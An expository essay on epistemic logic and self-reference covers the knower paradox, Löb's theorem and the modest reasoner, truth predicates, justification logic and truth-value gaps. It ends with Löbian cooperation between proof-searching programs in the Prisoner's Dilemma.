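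Alexander proves that Peano arithmetic, distribution and positive introspection, all taken as global axioms, are consistent with a local truth axiom, even when knowledge is a predicate. He interprets Kφ as "φ follows from the global axioms". Under this interpretation, the global axioms are true of the ordinary numbers, so everything that follows from them is true. The truth axiom therefore holds, although it isn't one of the global axioms. The Gödel sentence λ is also true, but the agent doesn't know it.

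*Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (Alexander and Pedersen 2023) shows that the same remedy works for the sentence δ and for a wide range of other background axioms. Alexander and Pedersen call a set of axioms *generic* if it stays true however much more the agent comes to know. A slightly weaker version of this property is enough for their result. Distribution and positive introspection have it when combined with the assumption that the agent knows every tautology, but no set of axioms that includes the truth axiom or negative introspection does.

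Negative introspection is impossible here even as a local axiom. The truth axiom implies that the agent doesn't know λ. By negative introspection, the agent knows that it doesn't know λ. Since it also knows that this is equivalent to λ, it knows λ, which is a contradiction. So Alexander's remedy works for S4 but not for S5.

It also has to give up models built from worlds and arrows, because, as Alexander and Pedersen point out, necessitation holds in all of them. They instead use models that assign a truth value directly to each sentence of the form Kφ, as if it were a basic statement. *A new modal liar* (Parent 2016) shows how easily an argument can assume what necessitation would provide. It derives a contradiction from "this very proposition is not necessary" without using the rule, but it assumes that the equivalence defining the proposition is necessary, and it applies the truth axiom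 at every possible world the argument reaches. An axiom that holds at all of those worlds is already necessary, so the rule would have added nothing.

Alexander also applies his method to the surprise examination. On the usual definition, an exam is a surprise if the pupils don't know its date just beforehand. The pupils' assumptions are then contradictory even without the truth axiom. But pupils who knew a contradiction would know every sentence, and nothing could surprise them. Anyone who accepts the teacher's announcement therefore accepts that the pupils' knowledge is consistent. Following Shira Kritchman and Ran Raz, Alexander weakens the announcement to "either the exam will be a surprise, or you know a contradiction". The pupils can no longer rule out the last day, because they can conclude only that an exam on that day would mean they knew a contradiction. With this change and a local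 truth axiom, the system is consistent if there are at least two possible days. Alexander's solution thus attributes the paradox to the pupils' confidence in their own consistency, rather than to positive introspection as Williamson's does.

### What the agent can no longer know

An obvious objection is that anyone who understands the word "know" knows that knowledge is true. Alexander answers with a distinction between objective and subjective mathematical knowledge, which Gödel drew in a 1951 lecture. A mathematician might know subjectively that her mathematics is sound, perhaps from long experience, even though she can't prove it. This is a good defence if K stands for what she can prove, but if K covers everything she knows, it includes her subjective knowledge and the contradiction returns.

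In Alexander's system, the agent fails to know even some instances of "if I know φ, then φ is true" that involve no self-reference. The global axioms are enough to prove Löb's theorem for K, so the agent knows such a conditional only when it already knows φ. Suppose Zoe is such an agent and has no idea whether there is a dog in her yard. Then she doesn't know that *if she knows there is a dog, there is one*, though almost anyone would accept that conditional.

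Dropping positive introspection removes this difficulty, at least for an agent that doesn't do arithmetic. The truth axiom can then be global for sentences about hens and dogs and local for all others. The routes from the repair of Ahrenbach's logic can serve as models of the global axioms, with any combination of facts about hens and dogs. So the only statements about hens and dogs that follow from those axioms are tautologies, and whatever the agent knows about them on Alexander's reading is true. Zoe can know that if she knows there is a dog, there is one, without knowing whether there is. Dropping positive introspection doesn't prevent the knower paradox, but it makes the remedy's drawbacks much smaller.

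### Machines that know their own program

The same trade-off appears in the older question of whether a machine can know how it works. Here K is an operator, and the machine itself produces a self-referential sentence without anyone adding one.

Every computer program can be given a number, and some programs print numbers, perhaps forever. If a program generates everything the machine knows, then there is a program, number *e*, that prints exactly the numbers *x* for which the machine knows "program *x* never prints *x*". Let *g* be the sentence "program *e* never prints *e*". Program *e* prints *e* if and only if the machine knows *g*, so *g* is true if and only if the machine doesn't know it.

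A machine that knows its own program can work out *e*, so it knows this equivalence. If it also knows that whatever it knows is true, the knower paradox follows. A machine whose knowledge obeys S4 and includes arithmetic therefore can't know its own program.

William Reinhardt conjectured in the 1980s that such a machine could still know that it has *some* program. Timothy Carlson proved in 2000 that this is consistent, even if the machine also knows that it is truthful. The machine can't identify *g* because it doesn't know which program it has. A truthful machine can't know both its exact program and its own truthfulness, so Alexander gave up the second instead. He used Kleene's recursion theorem, by which a program can refer to its own number, to construct a truthful machine that knows exactly which program it has.

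Alexander thinks such a machine could be useful in practice, and that calling it merely a "believing" machine would be misleading because we know it is never wrong. People are in a position closer to Carlson's. They don't know what program, if any, generates their knowledge, so they can't construct *g*, but they can still meet Smullyan's islander.

### Awareness and reasoning in steps

Alexander's agents still know everything that follows from the global axioms. Other logicians have tried to model reasoners with real limits. In Fagin and Halpern's awareness logic, each world has a list of the sentences the agent is aware of there, and the list can be any collection at all. Explicit belief (X) is implicit belief (B) in a sentence on the list (A):

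Xφ ↔ (Bφ ∧ Aφ)

Suppose Zoe explicitly believes that there is a hen and that if there is a hen, there are eggs. If "there are eggs" isn't on her list, she doesn't explicitly believe it, so distribution fails for X. Necessitation fails because a theorem may be missing from the list. Positive introspection fails because Xφ may be missing even if φ is on the list. Explicit belief therefore violates three of the four assumptions of Löb's theorem.

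Implicit belief still has distribution and necessitation. If it obeys KD45 and the language contains a Gödel sentence for B, the contradiction returns, whatever is on the agent's list. To avoid this, self-reference must be allowed only for X. For explicit *knowledge*, with a reflexive frame, take λ ↔ ¬Xλ. If λ were false at some world, the agent would explicitly know λ there, so λ would be true. Hence λ is true at every world, and the agent implicitly knows it at every world. If the agent were aware of λ at some world, it would know λ explicitly there, which would make λ false. The agent must therefore be unaware of λ at every world.

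A KD45 believer, unlike a knower, can be aware of λ in some models. Suppose there are two worlds, and the only arrow from each leads to world 2. The agent is aware of λ at world 1 but not at world 2. Then λ is true at world 2 and false at world 1, where the agent explicitly and wrongly believes it. But at world 1 the agent also implicitly believes that it is unaware of λ, the sentence it is considering. If we require awareness to be the same at every world the agent considers possible, which seems reasonable, the KD45 agent can't be aware of λ either. Awareness logic therefore avoids the paradox only for people who have never thought about it, which falls short of Ahrenbach's aim of a logic for people who have.

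In Solaki's own proposals, reasoning takes time. In one of her systems, each reasoning step is a move from one world to another. Her other system uses *impossible worlds*, where the laws of logic can fail. Before Zoe has drawn the conclusion about eggs, she can consider possible a world where there is a hen, and there are eggs if there is a hen, but there are no eggs. An extended version also counts the resources that reasoning uses.

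In a logic of this kind, distribution takes a step of reasoning, so an agent that believes φ and φ → ψ believes ψ only after taking that step. Likewise, it believes a theorem only after working through a proof. Both assumptions of Löb's theorem now come with a delay, which can make a paradox harmless. Suppose the sentence "I do not know this sentence after three steps of reasoning" has a proof that takes ten steps. The sentence is true because the agent doesn't know it after three steps, and the agent can know it after ten without contradiction. Steps of reasoning play the same role here as Anderson's levels of knowledge.

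But if we replace "three" with "a million", the proof still takes about ten steps. An agent that finishes the proof and doesn't forget it still knows the sentence after a million steps, which makes the sentence false. "I will never know this sentence", which is what Smullyan's native tells the logician, raises the same problem. We could block the paradox only by assuming that the agent never finishes a ten-step proof or always forgets the result.

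Step logics help more with belief, because people can drop beliefs. Zoe considers "I do not believe this sentence", notices that she doesn't believe it, and concludes that it is true. Now she believes it, notices that she does, and gives it up again. She never believes a contradiction at any one moment, and positive introspection never holds exactly because she notices each change late. This is probably how people handle the sentence. But "I will never settle on believing this" still causes trouble. If Zoe trusts herself to notice her settled beliefs and to keep them consistent, she can argue that she will never settle on it, and therefore that it is true. If she settles on that conclusion, the contradiction returns.

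### Five steps

Schuster and Horsten call their limit of five uses of distribution or necessitation per contradiction "a completely realistic job for a non-ideal agent". The table counts these uses in their proofs. "Combining" means going from two beliefs to a belief in their conjunction.

| Principle added | Necessitation | Distribution | Combining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-trust | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
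| B(φ → Bφ) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Positive introspection | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Negative introspection | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Weak introspection | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| No Moore beliefs | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

One proof exceeds the limit. Combining is also short for one use of necessitation and two of distribution, and if these are counted separately, the proof from self-trust takes ten steps, which a patient reader can still manage.

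The reply is convincing against any logic that relies on agents being slow, forgetful or unaware. Such limits may stop Zoe from finding out whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, but she can still follow half a page of reasoning about λ.

It is less convincing against Alexander, because his objection isn't about the number of steps. In each of these proofs, the last use of necessitation applies to a line that depends on the added principle. A person who follows the proof gets a justified belief in that line only if she justifiably believes the principle. Schuster and Horsten defend necessitation by arguing that the basic laws of justified belief are conceptual truths, so anyone who reflects on them is justified in believing them. That may be so for distribution and consistency, but Williamson has reflected on positive introspection for decades and rejects it. If it is nevertheless true of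 him, the proof doesn't reach the contradiction, because he doesn't believe the principle. Schuster and Horsten have therefore refuted positive introspection only as a law that people can recognise by reflection, and it could still be true of someone who doesn't believe it.

Their reply is strongest for the knower paradox, because the only premise the agent has to know is that if she knows λ, then λ is true, and most people would say they know this from the meaning of "know". But the six steps can't all be right, and apart from that premise, steps 1 to 5 use only logic and the way λ is built. Anyone who keeps the truth axiom and grants that a person can follow such a short proof has to conclude that the agent didn't know this instance of the axiom, however obvious it seemed.

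## Weakening truth and consistency instead

Ahrenbach requires knowledge to be true and belief to be consistent, so he looks for something else to give up. One can instead keep positive introspection, accept Löb's theorem, and drop the truth axiom or the consistency axiom.

### The modest reasoner

GL, the Gödel–Löb logic of provability, takes this option. Its principles are distribution, necessitation and Löb's theorem. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that a formula is a theorem of GL exactly when arithmetic proves it whichever arithmetical sentences one puts for its basic statements. Positive introspection isn't on the list of axioms because Löb's theorem implies it:

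1. φ → (B(φ ∧ Bφ) → (φ ∧ Bφ)). An agent that believes "φ and I believe φ" believes φ, so if φ is true, both halves are.
2. Bφ → B(B(φ ∧ Bφ) → (φ ∧ Bφ)), by necessitation and distribution from step 1.
3. Bφ → B(φ ∧ Bφ), by Löb's theorem from step 2.
4. Bφ → BBφ, by distribution from step 3.

Ghari (2014), in *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics and the Surprise Test Paradox*, reports a result of Craig Smoryński about the logic that combines distribution, necessitation and positive introspection with every self-referential sentence that mentions itself only under B. The ordinary formulas that this logic proves are exactly the theorems of GL. So any logic for a reflective agent that keeps distribution, necessitation and positive introspection is at least as strong as GL.

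In GL, self-reference also turns out to be dispensable. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin showed that each such sentence is equivalent to exactly one ordinary formula, up to provable equivalence:

| Self-referential sentence | In words | Ordinary equivalent in GL |
|---|---|---|
| η ↔ Bη | I believe this sentence | Any tautology |
| λ ↔ ¬Bλ | I do not believe this sentence | ¬B⊥ |
| μ ↔ ¬BBμ | I do not believe that I believe this sentence | ¬BB⊥ |
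| δ ↔ B¬δ | I believe that this sentence is false | B⊥ |
| ψ ↔ (Bψ → φ) | If I believe this sentence, then φ | Bφ → φ |

An agent that obeys GL is what Smullyan calls a modest reasoner. He believes "if I believe φ, then φ is true" only if he believes φ. He may be consistent, but by Löb's theorem, if he believes that he is consistent, then he is inconsistent.

The reason lies in GL's frames, where arrows must be transitive and cannot form an endless series, so no world has an arrow to itself. Every series must stop at a world with no arrows out, where the agent believes every sentence. Suppose that arrows lead from world 1 to worlds 2 and 3 and from world 2 to world 3, and that there is a hen at 2 and 3 but a dog only at 2. At world 1, Zoe believes that there is a hen and is undecided about the dog. But she also considers world 3 possible, and at world 3 she believes every sentence, so she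 cannot rule out that her beliefs are already contradictory.

She also can't believe that she is undecided about the dog, since at world 3 she believes that there is one. In general, a modest reasoner can lack an opinion but can't consistently believe that he lacks it. An agent that believed ⊥ would believe everything, so "I don't believe there is a dog" implies "I don't believe ⊥". A modest reasoner who believed the first would believe the second, and then everything. People believe that they lack opinions all the time, so for a logic of human belief this limit is a worse defect than agnosticism about one's own consistency, which most people have never considered.

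Löb's theorem also describes people poorly. Suppose a doctor tells Zoe that a pill works for anyone who believes it will work. She trusts the doctor, so she believes "if I believe the pill will work, it will". By Löb's theorem she then believes that it will work, but a real patient could accept what the doctor says and still have doubts. A defender of the theorem can answer that a patient who worked through the argument with the Löb sentence would come to believe the pill will work, and that in this case her belief would be correct, but few patients work through that argument.

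Without the truth axiom, K no longer stands for knowledge, so Solovay and Alexander keep the axiom and deny only that the agent knows it.

### Relying on one's reasoning

The modest reasoner may lose nothing she needs. When Zoe believes there is a hen, she looks for eggs without first concluding that her beliefs are true. The LessWrong post that describes a "metalogical belief" in soundness illustrates this with a chess program, which follows the rules of chess although nothing in its code states that they are the right rules.

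Under Löb's theorem, a modest reasoner can still trust every belief she already has. If she believes φ, she also believes "if I believe φ, then φ", because that follows from φ. She lacks this trust only for statements she does not yet believe.

But people often rely on conclusions when they can't see the grounds for them. Suppose Zoe finds a note in her own handwriting that gives the total of last year's accounts without the working. To use the total, she has to infer "this is the total" from "I worked out that this is the total". She can't check the working, so she has to believe that her methods lead to true results, in a case where she has no independent opinion about the result.

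A commenter on the post objected that an agent that accepts proofs in some logic, and also trusts that logic, in effect reasons in a stronger one. It can rely on a helper that uses only the weaker logic, but it has no reason yet to rely on a helper that shares its trust, as its own future self would. The author replied that the helper's other beliefs don't matter so long as it provides valid proofs in the weaker logic. That is true if the helper only has to produce such proofs. But if a successor is to do everything the agent does, including relying on unseen proofs, the agent must trust the stronger logic as well. The result is a series of logics much like Anderson's levels of knowledge.

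The commenter also complained that the post never specifies what an agent with a metalogical belief does differently from one without it. A person with such a belief can at least say yes when asked whether she trusts her own reasoning, and if she is sincere, she has stated a belief. A theory that treats her trust as a mere habit has to leave out that answer.

### "Whatever is known is true"

Gorbow keeps the truth of knowledge but states it differently. The truth axiom Kφ → φ is really a list, with one entry for each sentence. The principle behind it is a single general statement, that whatever anyone knows is true, and stating that requires a word for "true". Gorbow therefore adds a predicate T for truth, next to the predicate K for knowledge. Gorbow set out the system in 2023. Gorbow (2025), in *A Genuinely Untyped Explanation of Common Belief and Knowledge*, presents it again with belief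 treated first. On top of Peano arithmetic, it has three layers:

| Layer | Axioms and rules |
|---|---|
| DCB, for belief | There is at least one agent. Every agent's beliefs obey distribution. Every agent believes whatever DCB proves. |
| FS, for truth | A basic statement is true if and only if what it states holds. "Not φ" is true if and only if φ is not, and similarly for the other connectives. "Everything is so-and-so" is true if and only if every instance is. From a proof of φ, infer that φ is true, and the reverse. |
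| KT, for knowledge | Whatever an agent knows is true. From a proof of φ, infer that every agent knows φ. |

The "basic statements" in the second row don't include statements about truth or knowledge. FS is an older theory by Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard. KT contains the other two layers, and in KT the K of DCB stands for knowledge.

The knower paradox now stops early. Let λ ↔ ¬Kλ, and suppose the agent knows λ. Then λ is true (Kλ → Tλ). The next step of the argument needs Tλ → λ, which is not an axiom of KT. KT has only a rule for inferring λ from a *proof* of Tλ, and here Tλ rests on the supposition that the agent knows λ. Since λ is true and equivalent to ¬Kλ, the supposition does imply that the sentence "the agent knows λ" is not true. Oddly, the agent would then know λ, although it would not be true that she does. This isn't a contradiction in KT, because KT doesn't guarantee that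 every sentence is equivalent to the statement that it is true.

If φ is an ordinary sentence such as "there is a dog", KT does prove that φ and Tφ are equivalent, so Kφ → φ follows, and every agent knows it. Zoe can therefore know that if she knows there is a dog, there is one, even if she doesn't know whether there is. She couldn't know this in Alexander's system with positive introspection.

Positive introspection also needs care, because its usual form contradicts KT. This follows by the reasoning of the Consistency Disaster, since KT proves that nobody knows ⊥. Gorbow replaces it with the principle that an agent who knows *that φ is true* knows that she knows φ. Suppose that a sealed envelope contains the sentence "0 = 0". Zoe knows that 0 = 0, so she knows the sentence in the envelope. But she doesn't know which sentence it is, so she doesn't know that the sentence in the envelope is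 true. If she knew that she knew it, she could infer that it was true, so she doesn't know that she knows it. The revised principle allows for this, and for ordinary sentences that Zoe can identify, it amounts to the usual one. Gorbow proves that one can add it to KT together with a matching version of negative introspection.

The proof of consistency works by revision, starting with any guess at each world about which sentences are true. Under this guess, an agent knows a sentence if it is guessed true at every world she considers possible. Evaluating all sentences on that basis gives the next guess, and the process repeats. "There is a hen" gets its correct value after one round, and "Zoe knows that there is a hen" after two. The value of λ never settles. In a model with a single world, if λ is guessed true, then the agent knows λ. That makes λ false, so it is false in the next guess and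 true again in the one after. At every second stage, then, the agent knows λ and λ counts as true, even though λ denies that she knows it.

In this theory, the repair of knowledge creates a problem for truth. FS satisfies distribution, consistency, necessitation and the quantifier principle, so by McGee's argument it is ω-inconsistent, and none of its models contains only the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.

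Gorbow replies that any proof uses only a finite part of the theory, and that each finite part is true at every late enough stage of revision, where the numbers are the ordinary ones. This shows that KT never proves anything false about plain arithmetic, but it doesn't supply a single notion of truth that the whole theory describes. Rejecting the quantifier principle does little harm for belief, but it is much harder for truth, because a general statement whose instances are all true surely is true.

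KT also can't have its own necessitation rule as a general axiom. For each theorem of KT, KT proves that every agent knows it. But if KT had the axiom "every agent knows whatever KT proves", it could prove its own consistency, contrary to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The corresponding axiom therefore mentions only DCB.

### Common knowledge by self-reference

Gorbow's best argument for allowing self-reference is that it does useful work. The diagonal lemma supplies a formula C for common knowledge within a group:

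φ is common knowledge if and only if every member of the group knows φ and also knows that φ is common knowledge.

Each member then knows, by distribution, that every member knows φ, that they all know this, and so on. This derivation needs no axiom about common knowledge.

On frames, an equivalence of this kind can have several solutions, including one on which nothing is ever common knowledge. DCB rules out multiple solutions using Löb's theorem, applied to provability in DCB. Suppose that C and D both provably satisfy the equivalence. Löb's theorem lets us prove that C implies D by assuming that DCB already proves it. On that assumption, every agent believes that C implies D. If C holds of φ, each member of the group believes φ and believes that C holds of φ. Each member therefore also believes that D holds of φ, so by the equivalence D does hold of φ. The same argument shows that D implies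 C.

Löb's theorem, which is an obstacle in epistemic logic, thus fixes the meaning of common belief. But the argument doesn't extend to KT, where ⊥ also satisfies the equivalence for any group with at least one member, because KT proves that nobody knows a contradiction. Gorbow suggests defining common knowledge in DCB and then reasoning about it in KT.

The self-referential definition thus implies every item on the infinite list, but the converse requires the quantifier principle. Without that principle, every item could hold for the members without their knowing that all the items hold.

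Gorbow concedes that real agents don't draw every conclusion and treats this as a simplification. A more serious doubt concerns the step that KT blocks. Someone who reasons about λ and grants that it would be true if she knew it will immediately infer λ itself. In conversation, people treat "it is true that there is a hen" and "there is a hen" as equivalent, without checking whether the equivalence holds for that sentence. But the liar paradox shows that it cannot hold for every sentence. Someone who accepts that it fails for "this sentence is false" has a reason to accept that it fails for "I do not know this sentence". Of the proposals in this section, KT keeps the most of what people would say about their own knowledge.

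### Particular reasons

People who know something can often say how they know it. *Justification logic* replaces Kφ with t:φ, "t is a reason for φ". Its best-known system, Sergei Artemov's Logic of Proofs, has these main axioms:

- s:(φ→ψ) → (t:φ → (s·t):ψ). If s is a reason for "if φ then ψ" and t is a reason for φ, then the two together are a reason for ψ.
- t:φ → φ. Whatever has a reason is true.
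- t:φ → !t:(t:φ). If t is a reason for φ, then checking t gives a reason to think so.

Each axiom also has a reason, so every theorem has one. The logic corresponds closely to S4. Replacing each K in a theorem of S4 with a suitable reason gives a theorem of this logic, and replacing each reason with K turns any theorem of this logic into a theorem of S4.

The second axiom looks like the truth axiom but is much safer. Suppose that reasons are proofs in arithmetic, and take a particular t. If t proves φ, then arithmetic proves φ. If t doesn't prove φ, arithmetic can check t and prove that it doesn't. Either way, arithmetic proves "if t is a proof of φ, then φ". Löb's theorem prevents it only from proving in general that if φ has *some* proof, then φ is true.

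Ghari shows that self-reference can nevertheless produce a contradiction, using a sentence ρ that means "x is not a reason for this sentence":

1. ρ ↔ ¬x:ρ.
2. x:ρ → ρ, by the second axiom.
3. ¬x:ρ, from steps 1 and 2.
4. ρ, from steps 1 and 3.
5. t:ρ, for some reason t, since every theorem has one.
6. ¬t:ρ, by putting t for x in step 3. This contradicts step 5.

The last step is suspect because it changes x to t but leaves ρ unchanged, although ρ was supposed to be about x. The proof therefore needs a single sentence that denies, of every reason, that it is a reason for that sentence. If each reason has its own sentence instead, the contradiction disappears. For example, if proof 17 proved the sentence "proof number 17 does not prove this sentence", arithmetic would prove something false. So proof 17 does not prove it, and checking this within arithmetic gives a proof of the sentence with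 a different number. The sentence is therefore true and has a reason other than the one it mentions.

Ghari also finds a version that is consistent even with sentences like ρ. It keeps the first and third axioms but drops t:φ → φ, again choosing introspection over truth. Its consistency follows from that of GL.

One can define knowledge in terms of reasons by saying that an agent knows φ if *there is* a reason for φ. Melvin Fitting's quantified logic of proofs can express this, but the Gödel sentence λ then means "there is no reason for this sentence", and the knower paradox returns. For each x, if x is a reason for λ, then λ. So if there is any reason for λ, then λ, which means that there is no reason for λ. Hence there is no reason for λ, and λ is true. This argument makes λ a theorem, and Fitting's logic supplies a reason for every theorem, so there is also a reason for λ, which is a contradiction.

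The contradiction disappears in a weaker logic, in which a theorem is guaranteed to have a reason only if its proof doesn't generalise over reasons. The proof of λ generalises over reasons in its second sentence about x. For each t, the agent has a reason to accept "if t is a reason for λ, then λ", but it has no reason to accept the general claim that this holds for every t. Something like the quantifier principle therefore fails again, and Walter Dean and Hidenori Kurokawa have argued independently against a principle of this sort.

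Ghari's proof that the weaker logic is consistent with λ covers only a version without reasons for the axioms, which an agent with no reasons for anything satisfies trivially. Dean and Kurokawa give better support for consistency by showing that everything the weaker logic proves is true if one reads reasons as proofs in arithmetic. On that reading, λ would be Gödel's unprovable sentence. Whether one can safely add all self-referential sentences of this kind remains open.

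The missing reasons matter more for Ghari's treatment of the surprise examination. In one version, a teacher tells a pupil that there will be a test the next day, but that the pupil can't know this from the announcement. The announcement can be refuted in Fitting's logic, because it implies that there will be a test and the pupil has a reason to accept that implication. It can't be refuted in the weaker logic, and Ghari offers this as a solution. But proving the implication takes only a line of ordinary logic and no generalising over reasons, so a pupil who had reasons for the axioms could refute the announcement in the weaker logic too.

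As an account of people, a logic with explicit reasons has the advantage of recording how much work a conclusion takes. Two equivalent sentences can have different reasons, and a long chain of inference appears as a complicated reason. But most human reasons aren't proofs. The clucking gives Zoe a reason to believe that there is a hen, but there is no hen, so t:φ → φ is false for reasons like hers. It is true for reasons good enough to give knowledge, but people also readily make the general claim that if they have *any* reason that good, they are right. In the weaker logic, they cannot have a reason for that claim.

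### Sentences without a truth value

Another response is that "I do not know this sentence" is neither true nor false. Schuster (2025), in *The fixed points of belief and knowledge*, develops this idea by adapting Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth, in which some sentences have no truth value, to interpret truth, knowledge and belief together.

With possible worlds, such a construction can start by giving truth values only to sentences that don't mention truth, knowledge or belief. It then counts "the agent knows φ" as true if φ is true at every world the agent considers possible, as false if φ is false at one of them, and otherwise as still open. It repeats this step, and each round may settle further sentences but never changes one that an earlier round settled. Eventually, perhaps after infinitely many rounds, it reaches what Kripke called a fixed point, where further rounds settle nothing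 new. By then "Zoe knows that there is a hen" has a value. The Gödel sentence λ never gets one, because λ can get a value only after Kλ has one, and Kλ only after λ has one.

Unlike Gorbow's revisions, the rounds eventually reach a fixed point, because extra information never removes a truth value. Some definitions of knowledge break this condition. Suppose that someone knows there is a hen only if they wouldn't believe there was one if there were none. The worlds that matter for this conditional can change as more sentences get truth values. The usual argument for a fixed point then fails, but a different proof shows that fixed points still exist.

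This approach gives up classical logic, as Jerzak does. If λ has no truth value, then neither does "either λ or not λ". Nor does "if the agent knows λ, then λ", at least if one reads "if" in the simplest way, as "not … or". So neither is a law, and the truth axiom does not hold for every sentence. It still holds as a rule, since whenever "the agent knows φ" is true, so is φ. The knower paradox fails at its fourth step, which rejects Kλ because Kλ implies its own negation. That reasoning works only for a sentence that must be either true or false.

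Nothing changes for sentences about hens and dogs, and many people do react to λ by calling it meaningless or neither true nor false. But the theory's verdict on λ is hard to state. If λ has no truth value, the agent doesn't know λ, since people know only what is true. But "The agent does not know λ" is equivalent to λ, so it has no truth value either. Anyone who explains the solution therefore has to say something that the solution doesn't count as true, unless she uses a richer language, as in a hierarchy of levels.

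### Whether people are consistent

Giving up the consistency axiom might still be right for a simpler reason: people aren't consistent. The *preface paradox*, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, suggests that they shouldn't always be. Suppose Zoe writes a book about poultry that contains 300 statements, each of which she has checked and believes. In the preface she writes that, as in any book of this length, at least one statement is surely wrong. She believes this too, with good reason, but her 301 beliefs can't all be true.

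This example doesn't violate the truth axiom, because if one of the statements is wrong, Zoe believed it but never knew it. Read literally, the consistency axiom only forbids believing both a sentence and its negation, and Zoe doesn't do that as long as she never joins the 300 statements into one. With distribution and necessitation, she would have to join them, and would then believe both the conjunction and its negation.

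Dropping only the consistency axiom misrepresents Zoe, because an agent whose beliefs are contradictory and satisfy distribution believes every sentence, and Zoe doesn't. GL has the same fault. A modest reasoner may decline to believe that he is consistent, but if he wrote Zoe's preface, he would believe everything. Smullyan's modesty is almost the reverse of an author's, since it withholds trust from beliefs one doesn't have yet, whereas the author doubts beliefs she already has.

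The preface paradox is evidence against distribution rather than consistency, and dropping distribution while keeping consistency doesn't prevent the contradictions about belief. More ordinary cases do count against the consistency axiom. Someone may believe on weekdays that she can afford a holiday and, when she does her accounts on Sunday, that she can't. She still doesn't believe everything, so a logic that describes her has to give up both consistency and distribution. Positive introspection then causes no contradiction, since the agent can believe λ while also believing that she doesn't believe it. But such a logic would hardly ever allow one to infer from some of a person's beliefs what else she believes.

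People also treat a contradiction as a mistake. When the would-be traveller notices that she has believed both things, she drops one of them. Consistency therefore looks more like a standard that people try to meet than a description of them. A person could meet both this standard and the standard of being aware of her own beliefs. But if she can follow the short proofs about λ, she can't meet both and also be sure that she does. Like Smullyan's visitor, she would become inconsistent by believing in her own consistency.

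## Cooperation between agents without Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem is an obstacle for a logic of human belief, but it can also make computer programs cooperate. Ahrenbach mentions this use and leaves open whether agents built on his own logics would cooperate too. LSED becomes contradictory if every self-referential sentence is available, so the question only makes sense if the agents' language contains just the few such sentences that the game needs.

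In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns one point more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so players who reason this way both defect and get 1 point each, although both would prefer 2.

### Programs that read each other's code

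Now suppose each player submits a program that reads the other player's code before choosing. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) called a pair of programs a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different program. Two copies of CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, form such an equilibrium, because a player who switched to any other program would face defection and get at most 1 point.

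CliqueBot also defects against programs that behave exactly as it does but use different code. A more flexible program might run the other's code to predict its move, but if both programs do this, neither finishes.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. Let p mean "the first program cooperates" and q "the second program cooperates", and read Bφ as "Peano arithmetic proves φ". If both programs are FairBots, they cooperate:

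1. p ↔ Bq and q ↔ Bp. These are the definitions of the two programs.
2. B(p ∧ q) → (Bp ∧ Bq), by necessitation and distribution.
3. B(p ∧ q) → (p ∧ q), from steps 1 and 2.
4. B(B(p ∧ q) → (p ∧ q)), by necessitation on step 3.
5. B(p ∧ q), by Löb's theorem.
6. p ∧ q, from steps 3 and 5.

Barasz and colleagues credit Vladimir Slepnev with the first proof. They also point out that, if arithmetic proves only true sentences, FairBot is *unexploitable*, meaning that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

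Two FairBots cooperate, though it might seem equally possible for both to defect, each having failed to find a proof that the other cooperates. Löb's theorem leads to cooperation only because a FairBot cooperates when it finds such a proof. If each program instead cooperated *unless* it could prove that the other would defect, the same argument would show that both defect.

Two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different code and different axioms. They will cooperate if Löb's theorem holds for some common system, each FairBot can prove everything that system proves, and the system can prove that each FairBot can do so. For example, one FairBot could assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent and the other that it isn't, and they would still cooperate.

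FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, getting 2 points where it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. This second proof may assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without that assumption, two PrudentBots couldn't cooperate. PrudentBot defects against a constant defector only if Peano arithmetic doesn't prove the false sentence "the defector cooperates", and showing that it doesn't amounts to proving that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

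A FairBot that finds no proof would search forever. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited resources. It applies to programs that search only for proofs up to length k and defect if they find none. Two such programs cooperate if k is large enough, which may be surprising because each seems to need a proof about the other's proof about its own proof, and so on.

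*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) develops a version of this theory in which the proof assistant Lean checks the results. Levine (2026) writes in *Math for AI Safety* that how large k must be is still an open problem, and asks whether the necessary length grows only polynomially with the length of the programs.

### FairBot in Ahrenbach's logic

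In LSED, B stands for an agent's beliefs instead of proofs in arithmetic. We assume for now that both agents have the same beliefs, so one operator is enough. The definitions p ↔ Bq and q ↔ Bp are self-referential, since together they imply p ↔ BBp. But p and q occur only positively in Bq and Bp, so the definitions have a solution on every frame, and adding them to LSED causes no contradiction.

They also don't settle what the agents do. In a model with a single world that has a belief arrow and a knowledge arrow to itself, the agents believe and know exactly the true sentences, so every axiom of LSED holds. Each definition then requires only that p and q have the same truth value. This is the case if both agents cooperate and also if both defect, so LSED can prove neither outcome. If the agents believed only what LSED proves, neither would believe that the other will cooperate, so both would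 defect.

The agents could rely on knowledge instead, with p ↔ Kq and q ↔ Kp. By the truth axiom, p then implies q, so LSED can prove that such an agent is never exploited. Arithmetic can't prove the same of FairBot in general, because it can't prove that whatever it proves is true. But the model with one world allows both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so agents that rely on knowledge aren't guaranteed to cooperate either.

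### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a relative of Löb's theorem that doesn't require positive introspection. If a logic with distribution and necessitation proves B(Bx → x) → x for some sentence x, then it also proves x:

1. Bx → B(Bx → x), by necessitation and distribution, because x implies Bx → x.
2. B(Bx → x) → x. This is the assumption.
3. Bx → x, from steps 1 and 2.
4. B(Bx → x), by necessitation on step 3.
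5. x, from steps 2 and 4.

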